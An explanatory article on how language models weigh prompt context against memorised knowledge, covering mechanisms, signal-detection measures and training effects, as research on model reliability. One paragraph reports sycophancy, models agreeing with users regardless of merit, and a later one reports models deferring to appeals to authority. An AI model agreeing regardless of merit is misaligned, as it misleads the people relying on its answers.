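# How language models choose between context and memory, and methods that change the choice

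## Two sources of an answer and how they come into conflict

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its answer to a factual question can come from two places. One is its parametric memory ("memory" for short), which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The other is the context, which is the text in the prompt, such as a document that a search system fetched or a claim that the user typed. Often the two agree, or only one holds an answer. When they support different answers, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

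Much later work uses an example from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). The prompt falsely states, "The capital of Poland is London", and then asks for the capital of Poland. The context answer is "London", and the memory answer is "Warsaw", which the model gives when it has no context. Yu and colleagues paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts of this form, and the models they tested named one of the two expected cities at least 80% of the time. Because other answers were uncommon, a change in the output nearly always means that the model used a different source.

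The prompt does not make clear which answer the user wants. It could be a mistake that the model should ignore, or an instruction to pretend. Real uses raise the same difficulty, because either the context or the model's memory can be wrong.

### Why either source can be wrong

A model's memory goes out of date. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football world title, which Argentina held from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that finished training before the final has the old champion in its weights, and one sentence in the prompt can correct the error. Memory is also poor on rare subjects, which training text seldom mentions. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, without any context, on questions drawn from the Wikidata knowledge base. The model answered 43.4% of them correctly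 and 44.6% incorrectly.

A well-known failure caused by misleading context dates from May 2024, when Google had just put AI-written answers at the top of its search results. When people asked how to keep cheese on a pizza, the feature suggested they "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) traced the advice to what looked like an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. Another answer recommended eating a rock a day. *AI Overviews*, Google's account of the episode, explains that hardly any serious page discusses eating rocks, so the system drew on a satirical article that a geological software firm had republished. A Google spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks* called the errors "isolated examples".

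In both cases the model's answer accurately reflected its source. Pham and Tran also write that the model knew better. They did not test that model, but its training very likely favored the answer that people should not eat glue.

Sometimes a model has nothing in memory that contradicts a false page. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a reporter describes posting an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating technology journalists on a personal website. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating it. The contest never took place, so there was no true result to remember, and relying more on memory would not have produced a better answer. A model could at most have doubted the page. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a search engine's AI answers drew on a real company's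 fictional website and made an investigative reporter fear having missed something major.

A method that pushes a model toward its context would help in the World Cup example and do harm in the glue example, while a method that pushes it toward its memory would do the reverse. So for every method that changes the balance, we should ask whether it makes the model better at telling when the context deserves trust, or only raises or lowers its trust in every context.

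### Kinds of conflict, and how researchers make them

The Poland prompt is a context-memory conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues, following a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, distinguish it from two other kinds of conflict. In an inter-context conflict, the documents disagree, as when one retrieved page gives London and another Warsaw. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights are inconsistent, and the model answers "Warsaw" to one phrasing of the question and "Kraków" to another. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes intra-memory conflict mainly to contradictions in the training data. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, accordingly expects it most for facts that change over time or are disputed.

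Mixing up these kinds of conflict causes confusion about how common they are. Pham and Tran cite a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve contradicting paragraphs, while Augenstein reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in retrieved text and that artificial test sets exaggerate their importance. Both can be true if the 57% counts pages that contradict one another, since a model's memory may well agree with one of them.

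Natural conflicts are hard to collect, so researchers create them. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions paired with passages containing the answers and replaced every mention of the answer with another name. For a question about whom the United States fought in the First World War, the altered passage stated that the country declared war on Taiwan. The replacement could be an alias of the original answer, an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, an entity with a chosen level of popularity, or an entity of a different type, such as the United Nations in place of Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven.

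They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly from the unaltered passage and computed a memorization ratio:

M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)]

Here p(original) is the share of altered passages for which the model still gave the original answer, and p(substitute) is the share for which it gave the new one. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither, which were frequent. The models were versions of Google's T5, fine-tuned to answer from a retrieved passage. One trained on search queries reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%. On questions like those in training, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion).

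The ratio also rose when the training passages were worse. A model that had often been trained with passages lacking the answer tended to ignore passages later. This is a reasonable response to such training, but it becomes a problem when the later passages are good.

Longpre and colleagues treated the substituted answer as the one a model should give, so they added altered passages to the training data. This cut the ratio on the training questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy also rose by 4.4 points on unaltered news questions, a kind the model had not trained on, so closer reading did help when the passage was right. But the altered passages were false, and the training rewarded the model for repeating them. An evaluation that counts the substituted answer as correct does not detect this problem. Longpre and colleagues recognized the tension, writing that a model may have good reason to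 doubt the text when the substitute is the wrong type of answer. When a name replaced a number or date, their model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

By 2024 entity substitution was the most popular way to test models on conflicting knowledge, according to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024). Its weakness is that it can make passages less fluent. Human graders in the 2021 work found 84% of the same-type substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the originals. Xie and colleagues objected that models may resist such passages because the text is incoherent, rather than because memory is strong, according to *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024). They instead had a language model write consistent evidence for the false answer.

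Both designs remain in use, and *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) tests models on each. A substitution conflict is a single false sentence, like the one about London. A coherent conflict is a fluent passage that argues for the false answer, for instance by describing how the Polish parliament meets in London. In the paper's dataset, these passages are about 120 tokens long, and models almost always give the context answer after reading one.

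Neither design produces a real conflict unless the model has already memorized the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this on 31 models by asking for the facts without misleading context. Models with 1.4 billion parameters or more recalled at least 85% of national capitals and official languages. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters, from two older families common in this research, recalled none of the book authors. When those models repeat a false author from the prompt, this shows little more than that they cannot recall the true one.

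### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in question are transformers, and the methods for changing their reliance on context act on a handful of parts. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector and leaves the earlier contributions in place. The running vector at a token position is called the residual stream. If x(ℓ) is its value after layer ℓ, then

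x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a(ℓ) comes from the layer's attention heads and m(ℓ) from its MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron).

An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one, with the weights summing to one, and adds the weighted average of what it reads there to the current position's vector. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, 384 in all. Only heads carry information between positions, so "London" in the first sentence can affect the answer at the end of the prompt only if some head moves it there. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret the layer as a lookup table in which certain input patterns cause it to add certain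 content.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by an "unembedding" matrix. This yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them for GPT-2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In a comparison of two tokens the total cancels:

logit(London) − logit(Warsaw) = log [ P(London) / P(Warsaw) ]

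If the logit for "London" is 1 higher than the logit for "Warsaw", then "London" is about 2.7 times as probable. Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also divide this logit difference among the components that contributed to it, although a normalization step before the unembedding complicates the division. Yu and colleagues used this method to measure how much each attention head favors one city over the other.

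### Recalling and copying

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard account of how a transformer recalls a fact. In this account, when the model is given the Poland question without its false sentence, early MLP layers add many things associated with the country to the residual stream at "Poland". Information about the relation, here "capital", travels to the last token. Attention heads in the upper layers then attend from the last token to "Poland" and extract the one attribute that fits the relation.

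The evidence comes from disabling parts of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J while they completed sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". In GPT-2, removing the output of early MLP layers at the subject cut the share of subject-related words readable from the subject's vector by about 88%, while removing attention there cut it by less than 30%. Blocking attention from the last token to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. For 68.2% of the queries in GPT-2, at least one attention layer wrote the eventual answer to the last position as its top token, while MLP layers did so for 31.3%, so the account describes the usual route but not necessarily the only one.

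*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes a more complicated extraction step. Some heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes, including irrelevant ones. Others attend to the relation and promote a whole class of answers without favouring the correct one, and mixed heads do both. On this view, "Warsaw" scores highest because it is both Polish and a capital, so several partial contributions add up in its favour. It is less certain where the facts are stored. Augenstein reports experiments in which removing most MLP neurons barely changed a model's predictions, and suggests that attention weights may hold part of the knowledge. Geva and colleagues also found heads whose parameters link subjects to attributes.

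Copying from the prompt takes a shorter route. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's probability. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that suit this process. Each makes a false statement, such as that Google developed the iPhone, then repeats the sentence without its last word. GPT-2 small favoured the false word in 96% of 10,000 such prompts. The Poland prompt ends with a cue for an answer instead of a repeated phrase, so a head must find "London" by some looser match unless the model begins by restating the sentence.

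Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced both processes in one prompt. When GPT-2 XL gave the memory answer, blocking attention to the false capital in the prompt raised that answer's probability, and blocking attention to the country's name lowered it. Attention heads that they call memory heads and context heads carry the two kinds of information to the last token, where they meet in the later layers. When a prompt stated both the true and the false capital, the model chose the true one 97.6% of the time, but it copied the name from the prompt instead of extracting it from the country. A conflict between documents can therefore involve a different mechanism from a conflict between context and memory, even when the output is the same.

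### Tools for looking inside and intervening

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the token the model would favour if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to find that the context and memory answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested. The lens is an approximation and is least reliable in early layers. It also cannot show that the model uses the information it displays.

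Researchers intervene on a model's components to test how they affect the answer. In ablation, or knocking out, they set a component's output to zero and measure how the answer changes. A variant blocks attention between two chosen positions. This can miss information that crossed between those positions in another layer, so Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at once. In activation patching, researchers replace an activation with one saved from elsewhere, usually from a run on a different prompt, to test whether the saved activation carries the information that matters to the answer. For example, inserting an activation from a "Warsaw" run into a "London" run shows whether that one vector is enough to change the answer.

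Scaling multiplies a component's output by a number α while the model runs. A value of 1 changes nothing, and 0 removes the output, which is called ablation. Values above 1 amplify the component, and negative values reverse its effect. Li and colleagues measure the average change in the probability of a chosen answer. The same procedure can therefore test whether a component raises the probability of "London" or "Warsaw", and push the model toward either answer.

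## What it means for reliance on context to respond to reasons

If scaling an attention head makes a model answer "Warsaw" despite the false sentence about London, the model may have become better at recognizing false sentences, or it may now rely less on any sentence in its context, true or false. We can't tell which from a single correct answer, so we need definitions that distinguish the two.

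Let r be the model's reliance on the context in a particular conflict, measured as a log odds:

r = log [ P(context answer) / P(memory answer) ]

A uniform shift changes r by an amount that may vary from prompt to prompt but is unrelated to whether the context is right. Reliance is reason-sensitive if r rises and falls with features that bear on whether the context is right. A feature bears on this if it is more or less common among right contexts than among wrong ones in the setting where the model is used. It can belong to the text, such as a date or an absurd claim, or to the model's own knowledge, such as how consistently the model gives its memory answer. A method improves the model's judgement if it makes r follow such features more closely.

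A method can also clamp r, which means pushing it so far up or down that the model follows every context or ignores every one. The answers then no longer depend on anything that separates right contexts from wrong ones.

The definition of reason-sensitivity covers only features that the model can detect. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave models a photograph and a user's remark that they took it near a named place, then asked for the exact location. The models repeated the named place in 27.4% of answers when it was within 1.5 km of the true location and in 24.6% when it was 3 to 6 km away. The prompt did not state the distance, so Zhang and Wang do not count the similarity between these rates as a failure. However, the models also repeated places people seldom use as reference points almost as often as commonly used ones (22.9% and 24.4%). Zhang and Wang count this as a failure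 because a model can judge from a place's name how commonly people use it as a reference point.

### The odds that the context is right

How much should a model rely on a context, given what it can observe? Pham and Tran answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, where odds of 4 to 1 mean that one possibility is four times as probable as the other. For a conflict in which one of the two sources is right,

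odds that the context is right = prior odds × P(evidence | context right) / P(evidence | memory right)

The prior odds describe conflicts in this deployment generally, before the model examines the present one. The fraction is the weight of the evidence: how much more often such evidence appears when the context is right than when memory is right. If the evidence about the two sources is independent once we know which is right, the weight splits into two factors:

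odds that the context is right = prior odds × weight of evidence about the context × weight of evidence about memory

Suppose a search tool's pages give the right answer 90% of the time, so the context prior π is 0.9, and a model's memory is right on 60% of questions. If the errors in context and memory are unrelated, only the context is right on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions, and only memory is right on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The prior odds in a conflict are therefore 6 to 1 in favour of the context. If the page is a joke thread, and joke threads are 30 times as common in conflicts where memory is right, the odds become 5 to 1 in favour of memory. If the model also gives the same memory answer every time we ask, and such consistency is 4 times as common when memory is right, the odds become 20 to 1 in favour of memory.

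The rule requires a model to weigh evidence by how much there is, and current models do this poorly. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, gave nine open-weight models the results of coin tosses, either as a list or as a total, then added new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses count as much as 64 new ones in either form. In the models, the old tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 new ones when listed and 9 to 151 when given as a total. When a reasoning step first wrote the totals into the context, the range narrowed to 58 to 67. Two models can therefore give the same answer but need very different amounts of new evidence to change it.

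### Separating discrimination from bias

Signal detection theory, a standard method in research on perception, measures how well an observer tells two situations apart, separately from how readily the observer says yes. Landy's handbook chapter *Signal Detection Theory* uses the example of a person on a foggy street who must decide whether someone is approaching. The person combines sounds, smells and outlines into one number, the strength of the evidence, and says yes when it exceeds a threshold called the criterion. The number varies between occasions, but it is higher on average when someone is there. In the standard version, its values form two bell curves of equal width, one for each situation. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the observer's discrimination, usually written d′.

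In our case, "someone is there" corresponds to a right context, and "yes" to giving the context answer. Let H be the rate at which the model accepts right contexts and F the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

discrimination = z(H) − z(F)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The bias is −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for a model that accepts contexts readily and positive for one that tends to reject them.

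A model with H = 0.69 and F = 0.31 has a discrimination of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. A uniform shift toward the context could raise H to 0.93 and F to 0.69. The model would then accept far more right contexts, but its discrimination would still be 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. A method that instead gives H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 raises discrimination to 2. The last two columns give the share of contexts that the model judges correctly in two deployments, by accepting right ones and rejecting wrong ones.

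| Model | H | F | Discrimination | Judged correctly, π = 0.5 | Judged correctly, π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| After a uniform shift | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1 | 62% | 87% |
| After real improvement | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 84% | 84% |
| Clamped to the context | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 90% |

When 90% of contexts are right, the shifted model does better than the improved one, and the clamped model does better than both. A uniform shift can therefore be useful. Under Landy's formula, the best criterion moves when the prior changes or when one kind of error is worse than the other, with discrimination unchanged. If the improved model also moved its criterion to suit this deployment, it would judge about 93% of contexts correctly, more than any model in the table.

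Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, analysts commonly add half a trial to each count first. With this correction and equal numbers of right and wrong contexts, clamping gives a discrimination of exactly 0. If the two bell curves differ in width, moving the criterion alone changes z(H) − z(F), so a small rise after an intervention is weak evidence of better judgement.

The same separation appears in tests of language models on other decisions. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models decide when to act. On a tool-use benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. On the paper's own test, steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, moved the criterion without significantly changing discrimination. Training on correct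 labels moved the criterion and also raised discrimination. The steering result shows that an intervention can change how readily a model says yes without changing its judgement, though none of these tests involved conflicts between context and memory.

Zhang and Wang also asked models to judge claims that a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 78.7% of the true claims and 61.1% of the false ones, while Claude Opus 5 accepted 47.2% and 13.1%. By the formula above, discrimination is about 0.5 for Haiku and 1.05 for Opus, so Opus was better at telling true claims from false ones even though it accepted fewer of the true ones.

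### Testing on right and wrong contexts

A one-sided test, which uses only right contexts or only wrong ones, is misleading. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions from memory, and we ask it each question once with a right context and once with a wrong one. If it always follows the context, it scores 100% with right contexts and 0% with wrong ones. If it always uses memory, it scores 60% on both. An ideal model, which uses whichever source is right, scores 100% with right contexts and 60% with wrong ones. Always following the context therefore matches the ideal score when every context is right, and always using memory matches it when every context is wrong.

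In the example, the perfect judge cannot exceed 60% on wrong contexts, because rejecting a false page does not give the model a fact it lacks. Its best possible average over the two kinds of context is 80%. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) include the limit on wrong contexts in their definition of accuracy on false contexts, and they later use this measure, among others, to judge methods of training for what they call situated faithfulness.

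A two-sided test scores the model separately on right contexts and wrong contexts. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) built one from 1,294 questions after noting that a model can excel at rejecting wrong contexts "by simply always ignoring the context". When only the document was right, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, two leading models of the time, each gave the document's answer about 90% of the time. When only the model's memory was right, GPT-4o still gave the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude Opus 31%. Their discrimination was therefore about 1.0 and 1.8, a large difference that a test with only right documents would have missed.

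*Truth-Aware Context Selection* (Yu, Zhang and Feng, 2024) defines an acceptance rate, the share of a model's wrong answers that true information corrects, and a resistance rate, the share of its right answers that it keeps when given false information. A model that accepts everything scores 1 for acceptance and 0 for resistance, and a model that rejects everything scores the reverse. Both average 0.5, so the average can hide which way a model errs. Llama 2-Chat 7B, the model examined in the paper, was close to the accepting extreme. It chose the correct answer to 56.7% of questions without help, 88.8% with true information and 10.3% with false information.

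Methods that make a model more sceptical also need a two-sided test. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user regardless of merit, and researchers usually measure progress against it by how much agreement falls. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreement and tested both sides of each topic. Agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell by 20%. Testing only false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, would have missed this, because the model almost never agreed with those even before steering. Agreement fell much further, by 89%, where the model had agreed with both of two opposing views, mostly on matters of taste.

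A two-sided test also needs right and wrong passages of similar quality. If the right passages are originals and the wrong ones are clumsy edits, as in some substitution conflicts, a model can tell them apart by fluency. It will then discriminate well in the test but may fail to do so when a false passage is well written.

### Hard cases

A user may have a good reason to tell a model to ignore the context, but the user is then making the judgement, rather than the model. A model that obeys the instruction ignores right and wrong contexts alike, which is clamping. A milder instruction tends to produce a shift. When Zhang and Wang warned their models that the user's stated location might be inaccurate, the models repeated it less often at every kind of site. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points at sites that models could usually identify from the photograph alone, but did not change significantly at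 the other sites, because the models had nothing better to rely on.

A model may instead defer to the context only when it is unsure of its own answer. This meets the definition because the odds formula includes evidence about memory. Ordinary models show signs of this strategy. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give way to a suggestion in the prompt more often when their original answer was wrong, though they also abandon some correct answers. The strategy works only as well as the model can detect its own errors, a limit that *Room to Reconsider* (2026) notes for interventions that act only under such conditions.

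A model that knew exactly which of its answers were right could still be misled by false context. In the example with 100 questions, it could use memory for the 60 it had right and follow the context on the other 40. It would score 100% with accurate context and 60% with false context, the same as the perfect judge, but it would repeat any invention about the 40 subjects it knew nothing about, such as the ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists. Only a test that gives credit for declining to answer would distinguish it from the perfect judge.

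With the decoding method AdaCAD, a model's reliance on context responds to conflict and not to reasons. AdaCAD compares the model's predictions with and without the context, and gives the context more weight the further apart they are. Swapping the two predictions does not change the measured difference, so it can reveal a conflict but not which source is right. Pham and Tran found that when the context was wrong, the average weight was 0.375 if the model's memory was right and 0.367 if it was not, a difference within the margin of error.

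The size of a disagreement can still be informative when combined with other knowledge. In one example from *ClashEval*, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg from memory. It adopted a document's figure when that was 30 mg, which is correct, or 45 mg, which is false, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. A fifteenfold gap, like the one between 20 mg and 300 mg, is evidence against the document if the model's own figures are usually about right, but may be evidence against the model's answer if they are often wildly wrong.

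Trust in a source's name is harder to classify. If a medical agency's pages are usually right, its name is evidence that a given page is right, and relying on the name responds to reasons to that extent. But the name is a substitute for a track record, and anyone can attach it to a false claim. A test can separate the effect of the name from the effect of the passage's correctness by keeping the name fixed while varying whether the passage is right, then moving the name to a different passage. If the name raises acceptance of right and wrong passages equally, its effect is a uniform shift. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* found a similar effect, in which appeals to authority made models more likely to defer whether or not their original answer had been correct.

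In some tasks, repeating a false text is correct. A summary of a satirical article about eating rocks should report that the article recommends eating rocks. This fits the definition if "right" means right for the question asked. The article is a good source for answering "What does the article recommend?" but not "What should I eat?" A reason-sensitive model therefore has to respond to the task as well as to the text. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2026) tested this by placing the same conflicts between passage and memory in tasks that called for the passage, memory or both. Having the model restate the passage or give reasons for its answer increased its reliance on context, which helped when the task was about the passage and did harm when the task required memory.

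### The case for following the text

One can object that most users want faithfulness to the text they supply, and that a model that second-guesses it is a nuisance. Someone who uploads a contract wants to know its terms, not what contracts usually contain. A company that connects a model to its own records has more information about them than the model has. Faithful answers are also easier to check, because a reader can compare them with the text.

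Models still fall short here. When Sun and colleagues told models to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower on passages that implausibly contradicted its memory than on passages that agreed with it. More reliance on the text is better for such tasks. The objection is also strong when a user asks about the world but the documents are nearly always right, or concern private matters on which the model has no competing memory. Landy's treatment of consequences also applies. If departing from the text would do serious harm, as in legal work, the criterion should favour the text even if the model then repeats some errors.

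These are reasons to set the criterion generously, but discrimination is still useful. On questions about the world, a model that always follows its context is right exactly as often as the context is, so its accuracy equals π and depends entirely on whoever chose the documents. The people who received Google's advice about glue had not chosen any of the documents themselves. A model can also doubt a page and still report what it contains. Google's system could have reported that a forum post recommends glue and added that the post appears to be a joke.

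## What sways a model that nobody has modified

An unmodified model's reliance on context varies with many features of the prompt and of its training. Some of these features are evidence of whether the context is right. For example, a model's memory is more likely to be correct about a fact that appeared often in training, and a source with a good record is more likely to be right. Others are irrelevant to whether the context is right, such as the wording of the question, unrelated text in the prompt, or a second copy of the same sentence. Models respond to both kinds, and in several experiments the irrelevant features had the larger effect.

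### How well the model knows the fact

Using prompts about capitals, Yu and colleagues found that models gave the memory answer more often when training text frequently mentions the country or the false capital. Both effects are reasonable. A model's memory is more likely to be right about a country that appears often in its training text, and a model that has learned well that London is the British capital has evidence against London being Poland's.

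Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment with 47,299 prompts about 218 countries on 31 models, from the older Pythia and GPT-2 families to the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3. They estimated each country's frequency from how common its name is in web, Wikipedia and news text. In 17 of the models, memory answers clearly became more common as frequency rose. The largest Pythia model gave the memory answer to 11% of prompts about the rarest tenth of countries and 75% of prompts about the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, the figures were 11% and 9%.

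Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for this exception. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and may have learned about even rare countries so well that frequency no longer matters. Alternatively, their frequency estimates may not match Qwen3's training text. Qwen3-14B also showed no effect, but the reason may be simpler. It gave the memory answer to fewer than 3% of prompts in every frequency group, so frequency could make little difference.

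Larger models gave the memory answer more often. Across the 31 models and six types of fact, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of memory answers was 0.53 (1 would mean the share always rose with size). Part of this correlation reflects how many of the facts a model has learned, rather than a preference for memory over context. The correlation was about 0.8 for book authors and company founders, which small models mostly have not learned, and lower for capitals (0.48) and official languages (0.43), which all but the smallest models have learned.

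Confidence has a similar effect to frequency. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, summarise the findings of Yu and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues as a rule that models keep their own answer when they give it a high probability, and defer to the context on less familiar facts. Models differ widely, though, in how often they follow a wrong document. When only the document was right, the five commercial models in Wu and colleagues' test performed similarly, giving its answer 84% to 90% of the time. When only memory was right, the share of cases in which they gave the document's answer ranged from 31% (Claude Opus) to 63% (GPT-3.5). GPT-3.5's discrimination between right and wrong documents was about 0.7, compared with 1.8 for Claude Opus, and about three quarters of that gap came from how the two models handled wrong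 documents.

In newer commercial models, the effect of familiarity depends on the form of the conversation. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this by putting a false sentence before each of 450 questions, about subjects that ranged from obscure to famous as measured by Wikipedia page views. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer at least 97% of the time, and the subject's fame made almost no difference. In a second version, the model first answered the question without any context, and the user then replied with the false sentence, saying that a new source disagreed. Claude adopted the false answer for 95% of the obscure subjects but 72% of the famous ones. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 95% and 71%, while Gemini stayed at about 95% for both.

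A model's earlier answer may help by putting the memory answer into the conversation, where the model can compare it with the new claim, but it adds no evidence because the same memory produced it. Merely telling these three models what they had answered, in the same message as the false sentence, had little effect. Every context in the experiment was false, so we cannot tell whether a model that kept its answer would also have rejected a true correction.

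Jeripity Venkata tested whether models keep right answers more often than wrong ones, using the version that told the model its earlier answer. Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer in 57% of cases where its own answer had been right and 83% where it had been wrong. For the other four models, the difference was under 5 percentage points.

### How training data produces this behaviour

To find out why models come to rely on memory for familiar facts and on context for others, Kim and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university and a field of study. The researchers changed one property of the training text at a time, then tested whether the model could recall facts about these people, whether it could find facts about unfamiliar people in a passage, and which source it used when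 a passage contradicted its memory.

When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to take them from a passage, because nothing earlier in the document helped it predict them. When documents described each person twice, in different words, the model learned both skills, since it had to produce the first description from memory but could copy facts from that description into the second. The first description had never been wrong in training, and when the context later contradicted the model's memory, the model consistently followed the context, even on facts it could recall with high confidence.

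Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the first descriptions with false ones. As training went on, the model came to rely more on its memory than on the passage. Copying could now be right at most 99% of the time, so recall became the better policy once its accuracy passed 99%. But the model lost much of its ability to use a passage, and by the end it answered only 31.5% of questions about unfamiliar people correctly.

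Making some people far more common than others in the training text, as in natural text, largely prevented this loss. The model kept failing to recall facts about the rare people, so it still had to use the context for them, and its accuracy on unfamiliar people was 84.0%. When the context and its memory disagreed, it now followed its memory for the most common 5% of people and the context for the rarest 5%. This pattern did not appear when the frequencies were uneven but there were no errors. The model then mostly followed the context, however confident it was.

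The result partly resembles the odds formula for when to trust a context. The model learned from its training text how often contexts are right and weighed this against its confidence in its own answer. Kim and colleagues chose the errors at random, so false descriptions had no features from which the model could learn to recognise them. A model trained on the web can learn from real signs of error, but the error rate it learns may not match that of the documents it later reads.

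The Pythia models went through similar stages in their actual training. When context and memory conflicted, they first followed the context, then relied increasingly on memory, especially the larger models. Instruction tuning, further training on requests paired with good responses, can reverse this preference. It reduced Pythia-6.9B's share of answers from memory from 87% to 18%, and Olmo-7B's from 55% to 21%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the tuning data rewarded answers that stick to the supplied text.

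Fouilhé and colleagues found no such general direction. Training after the initial stage lowered the share of memory answers by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned version of Ministral-3. On book authors, the 8-billion-parameter models from the two families moved about 60 points in opposite directions. The researchers gave all the models plain text to continue, without the markers that separate a user's message from the reply, so the tuned models may behave differently in an ordinary chat.

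### Wording, filler and coherence

Before instruction tuning, Pythia-6.9B gave the answer from the context in 5% of the conflicts tested by Kim and colleagues and 70% of those tested by Fouilhé and colleagues. The two groups used different facts and prompts, and there is good evidence that the prompt alone can produce a gap this large.

Fouilhé and colleagues kept the false sentence fixed and varied only the words leading up to the answer. Qwen3-14B never favoured the memory answer after "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but favoured it in 95% of prompts after "Of course, the capital of Poland is". This 95-point difference was the largest across all 31 models, while the difference for the GPT-2 models was at most 16 points. The paper's abstract gives the largest difference as 80 points, but that figure seems to come from a test on Pythia alone.

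The words "of course" have no bearing on whether the sentence about London is true, though a model could reasonably respond to them because they may suggest that the writer is about to state common knowledge. A researcher who used only the first wording would conclude that Qwen3-14B ignores its memory, while using only the second would suggest that it ignores the context. Tests of methods that change a model's reliance on context can have the same problem if they use a single wording.

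Li and colleagues found a related effect when they told a model a coin's probability of heads and then showed it new tosses. When they asked one question, no number of new tosses changed the model's estimate. When they asked another question with the same correct answer, the model gave the stated probability as much weight as 54 tosses.

In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, only the larger models responded reliably to the word "not". Given sentences such as "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model favoured the false capital 97% of the time, slightly more often than without the "not". In the largest Pythia model, adding "not" reduced the rate from 51% to 9%.

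Irrelevant text can have a larger effect than negation. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens of text on plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question, Pythia-2.8b's rate of context answers rose from 29% to 93%. With this filler, the model favoured the false capital 64% of the time even when the sentence was negated. When the filler came before the false sentence, the rate without negation was only 41%. This is puzzling, because a simple copying process should work best on the most recent text. The same filler had mixed effects in other families, lowering context answers by up to 39 points in one Ministral-3 model and raising them by 23 in another.

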